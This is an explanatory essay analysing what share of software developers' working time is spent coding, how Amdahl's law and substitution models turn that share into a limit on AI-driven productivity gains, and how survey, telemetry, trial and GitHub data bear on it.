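# The share of software developers' time spent writing code, and how far it limits gains from AI

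## How the time spent on coding limits the gain from faster coding

The coding share is the fraction of a software developer's working time spent writing code, before AI tools speed it up. Surveys often put it at about a sixth. If writing code is 16% of the job, a tool that only speeds up writing code cannot raise total output by much, because the other 84% takes as long as before. Atlassian (2025), which sells project-tracking software to development teams, used the figure to make this argument in a report on its survey of 3,500 developers and managers. It wrote that coding assistants can "enhance the experience without improving it", because coding takes so little of developers' time and causes them little friction. In DX's newsletter article *Why aren't AI productivity gains higher?*, developers' most common explanation was that coding is not the main bottleneck.

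The arithmetic behind this argument is sound, but it gives a definite limit only after someone defines which hours count as coding, and only under assumptions that people rarely state.

### Which hours count as coding

In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the previous working week. Meetings and other communication took about 12% of the week, coding about 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. They also spent time on security and compliance work, customer support tickets, documentation, tests and maintaining development environments.

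"Time spent coding" can mean the hours a developer spends typing new code, which is roughly what the 11% covers. It can also mean all hands-on coding, including testing and debugging. In the Microsoft survey, adding debugging alone would raise the share to about 20%. A third meaning is coding's share of a project's calendar time from first idea to launch, which includes days when nobody works on the project because it is waiting for a decision or a review.

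*Beyond Code Generation* (2024), by the consultancy Bain, puts writing and testing code at about half of developers' working time, while Bain (2025) puts the same activities at 25% to 35% of the calendar time from idea to launch. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The share of working time is the relevant figure for total output, since working hours limit how much software a team can produce. Calendar time limits how soon a particular feature reaches users.

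### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer design links a task's share of total time to the most that can be gained by speeding it up. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole program.

For software work, suppose that one unit of output takes one unit of working time. Coding takes p of it, where p is the coding share, and everything else takes 1 − p. AI then makes coding s times faster. Coding now takes p/s, the other work still takes 1 − p, and the whole unit takes (1 − p) + p/s. In the same working time as before, the developer's output therefore grows by the factor

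gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s increases without limit, p/s vanishes and the gain approaches its ceiling, 1/(1 − p).

| Coding share p | Gain if coding is 2× faster | Gain if coding is 10× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.16 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 0.30 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

Under Amdahl's law, if developers spend 16% of their time coding, doubling their coding speed raises output by 9%, and a tenfold speedup raises it by 17%. Instant coding would raise it by about 19%. As tools improve, the gain soon depends much more on the share of time spent coding than on the quality of the tool. The maximum gain is 12% if coding takes the 11% of time that Microsoft developers reported, and 100% if it takes half, Bain's figure for writing and testing code together.

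### Time saved and output gained

The percentage of time a tool saves differs from the percentage of extra output it allows, and writers sometimes confuse the two. An article on O'Reilly Radar, the technology publisher's blog, puts writing code at about 20% of the job and concludes that optimizing it away completely would give only "a 20% speedup". But a developer who needs 80 hours for what used to take 100 can use the other 20 to produce 25% more. An Atlassian article on Amdahl's law for teams gives the correct figure for the same calculation, a speedup of 1.25 times. The error is small at 20% but grows with the share of time saved. Removing half of the work time doubles output, which is a gain of 100%, not 50%.

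The usual wording for these gains can be ambiguous. In Bain's 2024 article, developers reported a 30% improvement on the half of their time spent writing and testing code, which Bain converts into a 15% efficiency gain. If the 30% means hours saved, total time falls by 15% and output can rise by 18%. If it means code written 1.3 times as fast, total time falls by 12% and output can rise by 13%.

The O'Reilly article also concedes that its 20% may not include debugging, which could add another 10% to 20% of the job. It dismisses the question because AI-written code has plenty of bugs too. That may be true of a given tool, and it affects how much the tool speeds up debugging, but it doesn't establish what share of the job debugging takes up. If a tool did speed up debugging, the relevant share would be 30% to 40%, and the ceiling on the overall speedup would be 1.43 to 1.67 times.

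### What the ceiling takes for granted

Amdahl's formula fits software work only if developers put the time they save back into work, other tasks get no faster, faster coding creates no new checking work, and each unit of output needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Any of these conditions can fail, and depending on which does, the actual gain may be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

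Faster coding does not raise output unless developers put the saved time to useful work, whatever share of their time they spend coding. Bain reported in 2025 that teams with AI assistants see productivity gains of 10% to 15% but often fail to redirect the saved time to more valuable work. Developers in Atlassian's survey, however, said that they used the time to improve code, build features and write documentation.

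Atlassian's own results cast doubt on the condition that other tasks get no faster. In the survey, 68% of developers said that AI saved them more than ten hours a week, and Atlassian noted a large jump in savings on non-coding tasks. Coding at 16% of a 40-hour week takes only 6.4 hours, so either the developers overestimated their savings or AI was also saving them considerable time on other tasks. Even a modest speedup on those tasks matters, because they make up most of the job. Making the other 84% of the work 1.2 times as fast, with no change to coding, would raise output by 16%, about as much as making coding ten times as fast.

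Checking AI-written code adds work, which reduces the gain from faster coding. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying a task, breaking it into pieces, checking the results and correcting errors, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better AI agents then lower the effort per unit of work, but twice the work still needs twice the effort unless the agent needs no human effort at all. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is an assumption, and automated tests could break it for checking. Where it holds, the new effort enters Amdahl's formula as an extra term in the denominator. If coding takes 16% of work time, a tenfold coding speedup saves 14.4% of the original total. New checking equal to 5% of that total would cut the gain in output from 17% to 10%, and checking above 14.4% would reduce output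 below its original level.

Averages can also hide delays. In the queueing model of AI-assisted work in *Queue & AI* (2026), AI lowers the average time per task but makes very slow cases more common. Slow cases and finished work returned for repair delay the tasks queued behind them. Atlassian's article on teams describes a hypothetical engineer who completes the code for three features in one day but ships none of them because the people who must review and approve the work are in meetings.

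### When more code can stand in for other work

If software requires code and other work in fixed proportions, twice as much software needs twice as much of both, and a developer who can code faster has no reason to change the proportions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in which the proportions do change. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (requests to merge code changes into a project), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours, which is a gain of 33% under Amdahl's law. But the engineer can also keep spending four hours on each activity, producing four documents and eight pull requests. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, as METR supposes for illustration, that value rises by 41%.

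*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general result behind this example. If people divide their time to get the most value from it, and doubling every activity doubles the value, then Amdahl's gain on the old mix of tasks is a lower bound. They could always keep the old mix and do proportionally more of it, so they will switch to another mix only if it is worth at least as much. Provided the other three conditions hold, Amdahl's figure is therefore the minimum gain from a given coding speedup, although people usually quote it as the maximum.

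How much more it can deliver depends on the elasticity of substitution, e, a number for how far more of one input can make up for less of another. Zero means not at all. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the gain from a standard production function. With C for the amount of code, O for the amount of other work and a for the weight on code, output is

Y = [a·C^((e−1)/e) + (1−a)·O^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

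The developer has a fixed amount of time, and the best split is the one at which an extra minute adds the same output in either activity. Solving for it shows that a coding speedup of s multiplies the ratio of coding time to other time by s^(e−1). Putting the best split back into Y, and dividing output with AI by output without it, cancels everything except the speedup, the elasticity and the original coding share:

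gain = [p·s^(e−1) + (1−p)]^(1/(e−1))

When e is zero, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As e approaches 1, the gain approaches s^p, which has no ceiling but grows slowly. At a 16% share, coding would then have to become 76 times faster to double output. For any e below 1, the term containing s approaches zero as coding gets faster, so the gain can't exceed (1−p)^(−1/(1−e)). The economists Jones and Tonetti say economies of this kind have "weak links", because total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

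| Elasticity e, with p = 0.16 | Gain if coding is 2× faster | Gain if coding is 10× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.45 | none |
| 2 | 1.16 | 2.44 | none |

For a twofold speedup the elasticity hardly matters. For a tenfold one it separates a gain of 17% from a gain of 144%.

The ceiling rises from 1.19 with fixed proportions to 1.42 at e = 0.5, where code can partly stand in for other work. If coding took no time, the developer could give the whole day to the other tasks and do 1/0.84, or 1.19 times, as much of them. With fixed proportions, that is the entire gain. At e = 0.5, an unlimited supply of code also makes each hour of other work 1.19 times as productive, and the two factors multiply to 1.42. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) holds the other human effort fixed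 in its model, so its ceiling includes only the second factor, which is 1.19 for the same share and elasticity. Ceilings from different models are comparable only if the models treat the saved time in the same way.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, likens inputs with a low elasticity of substitution to left and right shoes, and inputs with a high one to butter and margarine. Code is like a left shoe when a person must specify, review and take responsibility for releasing every change. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI output that needs review has no value until a human has reviewed it, and they estimate a low elasticity of 0.25. Work outside the development team can also limit the gain. Bain notes that delivering code five times faster is not enough unless business teams generate demand, and operations staff deploy and support the software, at the same pace.

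Code can sometimes substitute for other work. A quick prototype may settle a question that would otherwise take a design document and two meetings, and automated tests can replace some checking by hand. Developers can also choose projects that need a lot of code and little coordination. The elasticity of substitution is probably higher at a three-person start-up than at a bank where every release needs several signatures.

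Cunningham warns that a single elasticity may still mislead when the speedup is very large, because the tasks that become much faster may be ones that nobody much wanted done. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it so quick. Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, and he had built almost none, which is evidence that they were worth little to him. Speedups on tasks like these should not be used to estimate s, which has to describe the code that developers were already writing. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff saved time by factors of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they did with a coding agent, but cautioned that their true gain in productivity was probably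 much lower.

The coding share also needs care, because p in both formulas is the share before AI. When the elasticity e is below 1, faster coding reduces the share of time spent coding, because developers move time to the tasks that now limit their output. If developers who already code five times faster spend 16% of their time coding, Cunningham's formulas imply an original share of 30% when e is 0.5, and 49% when proportions are fixed.

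## What surveys and recordings say about coding's share of the week

The 16% figure that Atlassian reports comes from the market-research firm IDC, not from Atlassian's own survey, so citing both companies as separate sources counts one estimate twice. A chart in Atlassian's full report, *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), splits developers' time into "Writing code: 16%" and "Other things: 84%". Atlassian credits these numbers, in a note, to a Survey Spotlight that IDC published in February 2025, and did not start its own survey until March. Atlassian's blog post on the survey gives the 16% figure without a source.

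### The question behind the 16%

IDC asked developers what percentage of their time in a typical month went to each task on a list, according to CodeCraftGuru, in *Developers spend most of their time not coding*. Danshyna (2025), in *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding*, gives all eight answers for 2024:

| Task | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Application development | 16% |
| Writing requirements and tests | 14% |
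| Security | 13% |
| Setting up automated building, testing and delivery of code (CI/CD) | 12% |
| Monitoring and managing application performance | 12% |
| Deploying code | 12% |
| Monitoring and managing infrastructure performance | 11% |
| User experience | 10% |

The answers add up to 100%, yet the list has no entry for meetings, email, debugging or reviewing colleagues' code. Developers must either have left that time out or counted it under one of the eight tasks. If they left it out, coding takes up less than 16% of the whole working week. If they counted debugging as application development, the 16% covers more than writing code. Atlassian labels the figure "writing code", which is narrower than the answer IDC's respondents saw.

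The answers also all lie within four percentage points of 12.5%, the share each of the eight tasks would get in an equal split. People who divide a total among listed categories tend toward an equal split, a bias psychologists call partition dependence. With a list of five tasks, the same developers might well have given application development a larger share.

Four of the eight tasks involve delivering software and keeping it running, and together they take 47% of the month. Other surveys suggest a much smaller share. Kumar and colleagues found that setting up monitoring was among the activities that took Microsoft developers the least time. More than 800 developers answered the October survey in Stack Overflow's *Tell us what you really, really… do not want to spend time* (2025). Deployments ranked in the bottom quarter of their daily tasks for time spent, and writing code ranked at the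 top. Stack Overflow asked for ratings from 0 to 100 rather than percentages of the week, so its results rank the tasks but don't show how much of the week goes to coding.

IDC may have surveyed people with broader jobs. After a 2021 survey, it described deployment, automation, performance management, user experience and security as part of developers' responsibilities, and its later answer list closely matches that description. News coverage of the 2024 results does not include the number of respondents or the kind of work they did, so the rise in application development's share of developers' time from 15% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 means little.

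Another popular figure has even less evidence to support it. *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding* (Lake, 2024) reports a statement by Amazon Web Services that developers say they code for just one hour a day, which is 12.5% of an eight-hour day. Danshyna points out that Amazon offered no supporting evidence and was advertising its own AI agent at the time. Danshyna adds that several veteran programmers told Business Insider they spend almost half their working time coding.

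### Saving more hours than coding takes

In March 2025, Atlassian measured how much time people thought AI saved them. Wakefield Research, a polling firm, surveyed 1,750 managers and 1,750 developers below that rank for it in six countries. The developers' answers are hard to reconcile with coding taking 16% of a 40-hour week, or 6.4 hours: 1% reported saving less than 4 hours a week, 31% reported 4 to 10, 46% reported 11 to 20, 19% reported 21 to 30, and 3% reported more than 30. Even if everyone saved the minimum for their answer, the average would be about 11 hours, or 28% of the week.

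Atlassian lists searching for information, testing, documentation, automating workflows and chatting with AI as the main non-coding uses, which may account for part of the gap. The wording of the question also matters, because Atlassian asked about time saved on manual tasks. A developer who has AI write a long set of tests may count the ten hours it would have taken to write them by hand, even if nobody would have spent that time. Reported savings can therefore exceed the time a task used to take.

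Overestimation is just as plausible. In 2024, Atlassian asked developers how helpful AI tools were for productivity, and 30% answered "not at all", 32% "slightly" and 38% something stronger. It now describes that result as only 38% reporting any time saving, which leaves out everyone who answered "slightly". In 2025, 99% reported saving at least four hours a week. The tools improved in between, but such a large jump is probably due partly to asking about hours instead of helpfulness.

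The two numbers also come from different people, IDC's respondents for the 16% and Atlassian's for the savings, so the savings don't show that the 16% is wrong. But they do make it unsafe to subtract one number from the other or to treat either as precise. The same caution applies to Atlassian's finding that half of developers lose more than ten hours a week to inefficiencies such as searching for information.

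### Microsoft's surveys of its own developers

A better-documented estimate comes from Microsoft. *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, analyzed 5,971 survey responses collected from the company's developers over four months. The survey asked about the previous workday, which is easier to remember than a typical month. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), reproduces the results for a typical day: coding took 17% of the time, meetings 15%, fixing bugs 14%, email 10%, testing 8% and code review 5%. The text of the 2021 paper once gives the coding share as 15%, but the fifteen shares in its table add up to 100% only with 17%.

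According to DX's summary of the paper, coding included reading code as well as writing it. In a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast, Thomas Zimmermann, one of the paper's authors, said developers spent 96 minutes coding on a good day and 66 minutes on a bad one, or 20% and 14% of an eight-hour day.

Counting bug fixing and testing along with writing code more than doubles the share, to 39% of the day. The day in this survey includes breaks, which took up 8%. Excluding breaks, these three hands-on coding activities made up 42% of the time.

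The pattern also holds outside Microsoft. In April 2020, Russo and colleagues asked 192 software engineers at more than 190 organizations how they divided their time among the same fifteen activities. The engineers were working from home because of the pandemic. Two weeks later, 184 of them answered again. Coding took 18% of the engineers' time in the first round and 20% in the second. Coding, bug fixing and testing together took 39% and then 42%.

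The coding share varied widely among the engineers. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 17 percentage points in April and 20 in May, about as large as the average. Many of these engineers must have coded very little and some for most of the week. An average share is a reasonable guide for a large company with a typical mix of jobs, but it may be badly wrong for a particular team. A team of people who mostly code has far more to gain from faster coding than a team with an average share.

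### Why the 11% is too low

Kumar and colleagues reported the lowest survey figure for coding, about 11%, which almost certainly understates the average. They converted each developer's hours into percentages of that developer's week, so the average shares of all sixteen activities must add up to 100%. The five largest shares they report in the text total only 43%, so the other eleven would have to average more than 5% each. But each of those eleven is supposed to be smaller than the fifth-largest, which is only about 5%, and the paper describes several of them as taking the least time of all.

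The likely explanation is that these are medians, which don't have to add up to 100%. Kumar and colleagues take the figures from a box plot, which marks the middle respondent for each activity. When a minority of developers spend very long hours on an activity, as the outliers in the chart indicate, the average is higher than the median. Total output depends on the average, because the hours of heavy coders count too. The survey's combined figure of 20% for coding and debugging is also approximate, because it is a sum of medians.

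The number is also low because it covers only coding new features. The survey listed refactoring (reorganizing existing code without changing what it does), debugging and writing tests separately. Microsoft was in the middle of a security push in June and July 2024, which lowered the number further, and one developer wrote that compliance tasks took up most of the week. The researchers tried to limit this effect by sending the survey out in batches over a month. Only 8% of the 6,000 developers invited answered, and nobody knows whether the rest code more or less. Even in their ideal week, respondents wanted to spend only about 20% of their time coding new features and 15% designing systems.

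In introducing a framework for measuring developer productivity in 2026, Microsoft wrote that developers across the industry spend roughly 15% of their day writing new code, and that in most studies hands-on coding takes up 25% to 30%. The 15% is in line with the surveys above. The 25% to 30% is well below the roughly 40% that Microsoft found in its own large survey, when it asked developers about coding, bug fixing and testing separately.

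### Surveys that find about 30%

Some surveys put writing code alone at twice IDC's figure. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) asked developers at the software company SAP to estimate how many hours of a regular week they spend on each of a list of tasks. Across 21 developers, meetings took 17% of the week, writing code 29%, debugging 14% and running tests 10%. The last three, which make up hands-on coding, total 53%.

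The sample was small and unusual. All the developers worked at two sites in California, knew Java and had volunteered for a study of AI coding tools, which probably attracts people who code a lot. The 29% is the developers' own estimate, and the researchers recorded their screens only during set exercises.

Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* presents a 2019 survey by Tidelift, a company that supported open-source software. Respondents spent 32% of their week writing new code or improving existing code, 19% on maintenance, 12% on testing, 4% on security issues and 23% on meetings and management. "Improving existing code" includes refactoring, which Kumar and colleagues counted separately, and perhaps some bug fixing. Counting testing as coding raises the share to 44%, and counting any debugging included in maintenance would raise it further.

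Bain's 25% to 35% is a share of calendar time, so it is not comparable with these estimates. Its figure for working time, about half, is close to the share the SAP developers reported spending on hands-on coding.

Differences in definition thus explain much of the spread, and differences in sample explain some of the rest. In the surveys that cover coding, testing and bug fixing in full, hands-on coding takes between 39% and 53% of the time. Their estimates for writing code alone vary more, perhaps because developers find it hard to separate writing code from debugging it.

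### What recordings add

Survey answers depend on people's memory and on what they count as coding. Telemetry, or automatically recorded activity data, avoids both problems but covers only what happens on the screen. The *Global Code Time Report*, from the analytics company Software.com, uses data from more than 250,000 developers who installed the company's code editor extension. The median developer coded for 52 minutes a day, or 11% of an eight-hour workday, ranging from 46 minutes on Fridays to 55 on Wednesdays.

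Software.com counts only active writing and editing as code time. Developers spent another 41 minutes a day on other tasks in the editor, such as reading code, according to a copy of the report on the blog The Tech Oracle. Adding those minutes to code time gives about an hour and a half, or 19% of an eight-hour day, which is close to the 17% to 20% in the surveys that count both reading and writing code.

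Only about 10% of the developers in Software.com's data coded for more than two hours a day, whereas more than 75% of developers in a 2019 survey said they did. Some surely overestimated. Others probably counted time spent thinking about code, reading it and looking things up, which can reasonably be considered programming but produces no keystrokes. The telemetry understates coding time because it misses code written in another editor and includes everyone who had coded on at least 7 of the previous 30 days, even people for whom coding is only part of the job.

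In a smaller study, monitoring software logged which programs 20 developers at four companies used over two weeks. The developers spent 21% of their time in coding programs, or about an hour and a half a day, 14.5% on email, and 11.4% on work-related web browsing. They rarely stayed with one activity for more than two minutes, which helps explain why people struggle to estimate their hours afterward. Some of the browsing was presumably for help with code, so the 21% may leave out some coding work. The log also doesn't distinguish writing code from reading it.

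More detailed recordings suggest that developers at their programming tools are mostly reading. In about 200 hours of work by 18 developers in the editor for Pharo, a programming language, editing took about 5% of the recorded time and understanding code about 70%. A later field study of 78 professionals put understanding at 58%. These are shares of time spent at programming tools, not of the working week, so the 5% is not comparable with IDC's 16%. They are also inferred, because a recording shows that someone has stopped typing but not what they are thinking about. Differences in how pauses are treated probably explain why active coding takes up more than half of the editor time in Software.com's data but only about 5% in the Pharo recordings.

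The time a tool can save depends partly on whether it reduces the work of understanding code. An autocomplete tool that saves only keystrokes affects a tiny part of the week. A coding agent that reads the existing code, finds the right place for a change and makes it could also remove much of the reading. But if a developer must study the agent's change before approving it, that checking uses up some of the time saved.

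### Which share to use

The right share for Amdahl's formula depends on the tool and the date of the survey. The formula uses the share before AI, so the surveys from 2020 or earlier, by Tidelift, Meyer and colleagues, and Russo and colleagues, are the most suitable. Their estimates are 17% to 32% for coding and 39% to 44% for hands-on coding. The surveys by IDC, Kumar and colleagues, and Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cover developers who already had access to AI tools, which may have changed how they divided their time.

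A share of 16% is a little low but not unreasonable for a tool that only helps to write new code. Coding agents also run tests and fix bugs, so the relevant figure for them is the hands-on share of 39%. That share limits the gain in output to 64%, compared with 19% for a share of 16%.

| Source | Method | What counts as coding | Share | With testing and debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, as given by Danshyna | Estimate for a typical month, 2024 | Application development | 16% | Not separated |
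| Meyer and colleagues | Recall of the previous workday | Reading and writing code | 17% | 39% |
| Russo and colleagues | Recall of the past week, 2020 | Coding | 18–20% | 39–42% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Recall of the past week, 2024 | Coding new features | 11% (probably a median) | About 20%, without tests |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | Estimate for a regular week | Writing code | 29% | 53% |
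| Tidelift, as given by Sonar | Survey, 2019 | Writing or improving code | 32% | At least 44% |
| *Global Code Time Report* | Editor telemetry | Active writing and editing | 11% of an eight-hour day | Not separated |

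## Whether faster coding has led to more finished software

A coding share of 16% limits the gain in output to 19% only if the rest of the job takes as long as before. Engineers who use AI report that other parts of the job have changed too. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 answered both times. In April, 82% of the 101 respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2% said they spent more. On average, they also reported spending less time on testing and refactoring. Code review was the only one of six tasks on which they reported spending more time on average, and the increase was small.

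Among the engineers who answered twice, the time spent on any single task didn't change significantly over the six months, but the balance shifted from designing, writing and refactoring code toward reviewing, testing and debugging it. In their written answers, engineers also described directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it, which fits none of the six tasks. Vella and Blincoe call this "supervisory engineering work". It takes up some of the time saved on writing code, while faster testing and refactoring save additional time. The questionnaire can't show which effect is larger, because engineers reported whether tasks took more or less time, not how many hours they took.

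Developers may also overlook changes in their own habits. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of editor logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote and deleted much more code and switched between tasks more often. Yet most of the 62 developers in a separate survey noticed little change apart from higher productivity.

### Timing tasks with and without AI

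A randomized trial can measure the net effect on time without relying on people's impressions. METR ran one in early 2025, with tools that are now well out of date (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

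Screen recordings help explain the result. In 84 hours of usable video, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. But they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they also had to write prompts. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The new work took more time than the AI saved, so there was no overall gain for the share of time spent coding to limit. The developers' deep knowledge of their projects probably contributed to this result, since it left less for AI to add.

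METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but the design no longer worked. Many developers refused to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

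METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, enough to complete 22% more tasks in the same hours. It estimated a 4% cut for 47 new recruits. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. METR thinks both are probably too low, because the developers and tasks missing from the data were probably those that AI would have sped up most.

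### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured output instead of time. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, and combined public records of their work with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and return a finished pull request. The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool.

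| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All together (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

AI has increased the amount of finished software far less than the amount of code. Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741% but releases by 20%.

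The last column adds up estimates from different groups of developers. The autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures come from developers who adopted agents in 2025, so the 30% total increase in releases was not observed in any single group. That total also leaves out any contribution from autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

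People may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had a similar commit record and was active on the same date one year earlier. Using the previous year also avoided comparing adopters with people who were using AI without being detected. The two groups' output followed similar trends before adoption.

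As a further check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Commits jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, but the increase soon faded. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run, perhaps partly because Docker is useful. Both effects are far smaller than the 109% increase for interactive agents, so selection probably explains only a small part of the rise in commits. The 20% rise in releases is less certain, because a bias of a few percentage points would account for a much larger share of it.

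The release figures also cover fewer people. Demirer and colleagues measured each developer's growth against earlier output, so they had to drop everyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption, leaving about 12% of those who adopted agents. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but hardly at all among adopters of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. The researchers can't tell whether the tools or their users account for the difference.

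All these figures are averages of each developer's percentage gain, and such an average can be much higher than the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

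### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Files combine lines of code with the work of organizing them, for example, and releases combine projects with the work of preparing them for users. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the earlier stage's output and human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

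[0.75·A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. Applying the formula five times to the 228% rise in lines of code from autocomplete gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% in the data. In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%.

Interactive agents raised releases by about twice that much, so under the model they must do more than write code. Demirer and colleagues suggest that they may also help developers prepare commits and pull requests. The evidence is indirect, since the model is highly simplified and the estimate for autocomplete releases is imprecise.

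The elasticity of 0.25 applies separately at each of five steps, so it is not the elasticity between coding and all other work. The human limits are also not permanent. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people to merge, release and maintain software.

### Testing the 19% ceiling

A 30% rise in releases is well above the 19% ceiling that Amdahl's law implies if coding takes 16% of developers' working time. Even if coding became instantaneous, output could rise by 30% only if coding had taken at least 23% of working time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% range for the sum of the two release estimates is about 21% to 40% if their errors are independent. The 20% gain from interactive agents alone, however, is compatible with the ceiling.

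Murat Demirbas, who writes a blog on distributed computing, used the same data to work out what coding share would fit Amdahl's law. Demirbas treated the growth in commits as the coding speedup and the growth in releases as the total gain. This gave a coding share of 35% for autocomplete, 32% for interactive agents and 36% for all tools together. With a share of 35%, output could rise by at most about 53%, however fast coding became. Demirbas finds these shares plausible because developers, if asked, would probably say they spend 20% to 40% of their week writing code.

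The 36% needs correcting because it is based on commits that include the work of autonomous agents and releases that don't. Without those agents' commits, the share rises to about 40% and the ceiling to about 1.65.

A more serious problem is that weekly commits depend on how long people spend coding as well as how fast they code. If they spend less time coding than before, as most of Vella and Blincoe's respondents said, the speedup is larger than the growth in commits, and the implied share of time spent coding is smaller. Amdahl's law also assumes that code and finished software grow together, whereas commits grew several times as much as releases. Demirbas's figure is therefore a rough consistency check, not a measurement of how developers spend their time.

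The simplest explanation for the 30% gain is that agents speed up all hands-on coding. That work takes up 39% of developers' time, so speeding it up could raise output by at most 64%. The 16% figure also covers people's whole jobs, while Demirer and colleagues counted only work on public projects, which probably involves less administration.

Differences between developers also affect the ceiling on gains. If half of all developers never coded and the other half coded 32% of the time, the average share would be 16%. The ceiling calculated from that average would be 19%, but the average of the developers' individual ceilings would be 24%.

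Agents may also save time on work other than coding, such as describing changes for reviewers, which would break the assumption behind the ceiling. The assumption would also fail if extra code could replace some of that other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between coding and other work, a 30% gain is possible when coding takes 16% of developers' time, but only if coding becomes about 19 times as fast.

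Longer hours could also explain the gap, because GitHub records output, not working time. Developers at the 19% ceiling would need to work only 9% more hours to produce 30% more. Someone who enjoys a new tool might easily spend that much extra time on a personal project.

Part of the gain could come from more active developers being more likely to adopt AI tools. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) cites a two-year study of a large IT organization in which Copilot users were more active than non-users even before the organization introduced the tool. Demirer and colleagues' matching removes most differences in past activity, but it doesn't account for developers who adopt an agent because a big project is about to start.

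Releases may also have become smaller. If AI makes it easier to publish an update, a developer may split the same work into more releases. Demirer and colleagues point out that splitting work into more commits or pull requests would make the gains shrink less from stage to stage, so it can't explain why they shrink. However, smaller releases would make 30% an overestimate of the gain in output, which matters when comparing that gain with the ceiling.

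The broader coding share is the best supported of these explanations because it is based on surveys from before AI tools. The results are therefore evidence against 19% as a general limit on the gains from coding agents, but they don't show that developers spent more than 16% of their time writing code.

### More software, but not more use

The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output. A release may contain a year's work or a one-line fix, and release counts don't measure quality. Teams that run a website may update it many times a day without ever publishing a release on GitHub. The data also omit private projects, where companies keep most of their internal software.

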